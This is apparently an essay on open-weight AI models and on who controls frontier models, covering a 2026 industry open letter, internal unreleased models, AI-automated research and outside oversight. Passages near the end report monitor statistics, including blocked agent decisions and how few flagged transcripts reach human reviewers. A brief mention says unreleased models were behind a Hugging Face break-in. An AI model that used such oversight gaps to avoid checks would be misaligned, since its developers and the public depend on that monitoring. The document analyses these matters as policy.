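Google DeepMind was in a different position with AlphaFold 2, which learned mainly from protein structures in a public archive. The company published the code and weights in 2021. By then a small academic team had come close to matching the system, so secrecy would have protected little. DeepMind's researchers also wanted other scientists to use and cite their work, a benefit the rule leaves out.

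### The July 2026 open letter

In July 2026, a coalition of technology companies, led by Nvidia and Microsoft according to Fortune (2026), asked American policymakers to support open-weight models. Their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), argues that open weights lower costs through competition, prevent customers from being locked in to one supplier and let more organisations build on advanced models. It also argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

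Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories to the letter by early August and thought it was meant to prevent American limits on open weights. Meta, Google and Amazon signed, and OpenAI joined later, but Anthropic is not on the list.

Many of the signatories would gain under the release rule. Nvidia sells chips, and cloud companies sell hosting. DoorDash and Spotify buy AI services, so free models would lower their costs, and they have no model fees to lose. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence for the signatories' arguments, though their interests don't make those arguments wrong.

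The argument about competition is mostly sound for companies that adapt models, but the argument about lock-in is weaker. Open weights let a customer keep using a model even if its developer raises prices or closes down. However, a customer who switches to a different model may still lose the benefit of its experience with the first one.

The letter accepts that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It answers that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses. This works well for ordinary software, where users can install a corrected version, but less well against someone who wants the dangerous version, since a correction can't remove the copy they already have.

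The letter offers much less on scarce data. Its signatories ask policymakers to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests, but they don't commit to publishing any data of their own. Several of them, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, have some of the largest private collections in the world. A government programme could give newcomers useful public data, but the signatories' user records would stay private.

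## Who would control powerful models

Control depends on who can train a frontier model, who can change or withdraw it, and who can use the strongest version. Different organisations can hold these powers, so market share is a poor guide to who controls a model. Microsoft sells Copilot, for example, but OpenAI trained the models behind it. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, but Cursor has retrained its own copy, which Moonshot can't take back. A business that rents access to Claude, by contrast, has to accept any changes Anthropic makes, even if Anthropic withdraws the model.

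### From market share to power

Korinek and Vipra consider what would happen if a few firms controlled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. Such AI could do the work of lawyers, engineers and civil servants alike, so the market for models would become the whole economy. Control of that market would give the firms an "unprecedented accumulation of power" that extended into politics and social life. Korinek and Vipra therefore see competition policy as a way to limit power as well as prices. They call the scenario speculative and note that concentration would hardly matter if AI added only 0.07% a year to growth, as the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024.

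A firm whose model did most of a government's paperwork could threaten to withdraw it, or could quietly change how the model handled a disputed issue. A firm could also give favoured customers a better version of its model. Korinek and Vipra mention a mild case, in which OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4 and so an advantage over their competitors. They suggest rules against such discrimination, like those for electricity suppliers.

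People who expect rapid diffusion reply that followers will soon offer the same capability, so nobody can exclude others for long. However, Goldstein and Salib also sketch a future in which AI companies have no monopoly power and razor-thin profit margins but are still "immensely powerful". This is quite possible. If four firms each did a quarter of the economy's cognitive work at cost, a customer could leave any firm that threatened it, provided the others had spare chips. But price competition and thin profits would do little to limit what a firm could do with a stronger model that it didn't sell, though diffusion would limit it.

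The protection that diffusion gives depends on the pace of progress. At the 13.3 index points a year that Ivanov measured for open-weight models, a 93-day lag is a gap of about 3.4 points. If the pace doubled and the lag stayed the same, the gap would be about 6.8 points.

### Three cases

| What happens | Who gains control | What open weights change | Present facts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data advantages fade and copying is quick | Many developers | Anyone with enough chips can run and alter a near-frontier model, and nobody can withdraw it | Moonshot trails the frontier by about three months with a tiny fraction of the leaders' revenue |
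| Scarce data is the bottleneck | Data owners, and developers with exclusive access | Outsiders can use what a model learned but can't train its successor on the same records | None of the sixteen open releases that Mozilla examined included its full data recipe |
| Computing power replaces data | Owners of chips, and developers who can rent them in bulk | Outsiders can have a copy, but large owners can run far more copies | Five companies own about 71% of AI computing power |

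If copying is quick, the ability to train strong models spreads to dozens of developers, but not to the general public. Even running a downloaded model can take many chips. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter, its weights alone would need the memory of eleven H100s. A university could rent that many. Most individuals would still depend on a hosting company, though they could choose among several.

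Owners of scarce data would have more bargaining power, but only limited control over the models. A hospital group can refuse to renew a licence, but it can't easily make a developer remove what a model has already learned. Its influence lasts only if the developer keeps needing new records or the contract restricts how the developer uses the model. Data owners seem to have little influence over general-purpose models at present, because the leading developers can easily afford their licences. Hospitals would have more influence over a model for diagnosing rare diseases.

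If computing power replaces data, developers need chips for research as well as for training. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI agents a day. At that rate, a hundred researchers would use $575 million worth in 250 days, more than most developers behind the frontier could afford. Chip owners and developers would then share control uneasily. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and a cloud company can refuse to renew a contract, but the two developers still decide how their models behave.

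The quick-copying scenario best fits capabilities that are already a few months old. At the frontier, computing power seems to matter more, while scarce data matters most in fields such as medicine. Control over ordinary AI could therefore become more widespread while control over the strongest models becomes more concentrated.

### Models that stay inside the company

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described internal debates in which some people want to reserve future frontier models for internal use and others want the companies to stop training new ones.

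Mills describes a debate and reports no decision. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Unreleased models have already had effects outside the companies that built them. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for over 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind a break-in at Hugging Face.

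A model that a company uses only internally has no market share, so the usual measures of concentration would leave it out. The company could still use it for research or to find weaknesses in other people's software, and rivals couldn't distil its answers. If the internal model is nine months ahead of the public frontier, an open-weight developer three months behind that frontier is a year behind the internal model.

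Mills also describes a compromise in which companies keep the model but sell products based on it for business, science and mathematics. A customer might submit a problem and receive a proof without having open access to the model. This would spread some of the benefits, and a rival would probably learn less from a finished proof than from unrestricted access. But the company would decide which problems to accept. Rules against discrimination could cover how the company treats customers, but not its own use of the model.

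However, if the leaders stopped releasing new models, followers might match the leaders' last public models within months and take the customers who help pay for the leaders' chips. A leader could keep its strongest model private for long only if using it internally made money or investors were willing to wait for returns.

### Automated research and private records

A company can also use its strongest model to build the next one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways for the public to track this. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. These figures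 are rough, partly because Claude models rated how automated each task was.

OpenAI measures something different, the share of tasks that its agents finish without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

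People still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI assistance speeds up AI development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

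Outsiders can't check most of the underlying evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it had seen, which included data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and internal models' scores.

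Research records will plausibly become an important kind of scarce data, though this is an inference. When an agent tests a change to a training method, it can record the change, the cost and the result, even if the test fails. The developer could use these records to choose later experiments or to train better research agents. Rivals would not see them, even if the developer published its model's weights.

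The leader's records of failed experiments would probably do more to stop a rival from overtaking it than from following it. Suppose 1,000 experiments yield 20 useful changes. A follower that learns about those 20 from papers or former employees doesn't need to run the other 980. But a rival that wants to go further than the leader would also benefit from knowing which ideas failed.

The redactions show that Anthropic considers its internal information valuable to rivals, but they don't measure how valuable experiment records are. Returns to these records probably diminish too, especially if agents run many similar tests.

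Faster research could widen the leader's advantage even without such records. If the leader works twice as fast for a year, a follower that starts three months behind and keeps to the old pace ends up 15 months behind, measured at the old pace. If the leader works 1.4 times as fast, the follower ends up about eight months behind. But followers can use released models to speed up their own research, so the gap would grow this much only if leaders kept the best research tools to themselves. The lag between public models hasn't widened this year, but that comparison leaves out internal models.

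In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power. Better models supply more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings strengthen the case for each step, but he still finds it plausible that experiments will run short of computing power, and he considers runaway acceleration "far from inevitable". If experiments do run short, chip owners will keep much of their influence even after AI does most of the research.

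### Whether wider control is safer

Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that policies to promote competition could conflict with safety. Competing developers may cut corners on safety to get ahead, and open release would no longer be acceptable for a model that posed severe risks. They accept that society may then have to give up some competition.

The number of people who hold a dangerous model matters because a single failure can cause a catastrophe. If each holder independently has a 1% chance a year of allowing one, the risk is about 3% a year with three holders and 63% with a hundred.

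A few companies are also easier to supervise. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and found that its real-time monitor had blocked roughly 20,000 of them, or about 0.002%. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without such a monitor. But central oversight can also be limited. Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only about 50 go to human reviewers.

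The case for wider control is that the few who control powerful models may themselves be dangerous. If one company has by far the strongest model, nobody else has comparable tools for detecting or resisting abuse by that company. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the safety risks were. The Hugging Face break-in also shows that a model can do harm outside a company even if the company hasn't released it.

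More holders can also mean more defenders. In the example with a hundred holders, if defenders with equally good models stopped nine catastrophes in ten, the yearly risk would fall from 63% to about 10%. That risk is still higher than with three holders, but it might be acceptable if the alternative were a company that nobody could restrain. Defenders have a reasonable chance in cybersecurity, where they can use AI to find and fix faults before attackers exploit them. They have a much worse chance in biology, because a pathogen can spread faster than anyone can produce a vaccine.

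Governments could instead share oversight of the model without sharing the model itself. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives an idea of what outside oversight can achieve. METR saw a private version of the report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

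Anthropic invited this scrutiny and could redact the results. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company, which would give legislators access without Anthropic's consent. For models that could cause irreversible harm, compulsory inspection seems a safer check on whoever controls them than publishing the weights. For less dangerous models, open weights limit a developer's power more reliably than inspection, because users can keep their copies whatever the developer or its inspectors decide.
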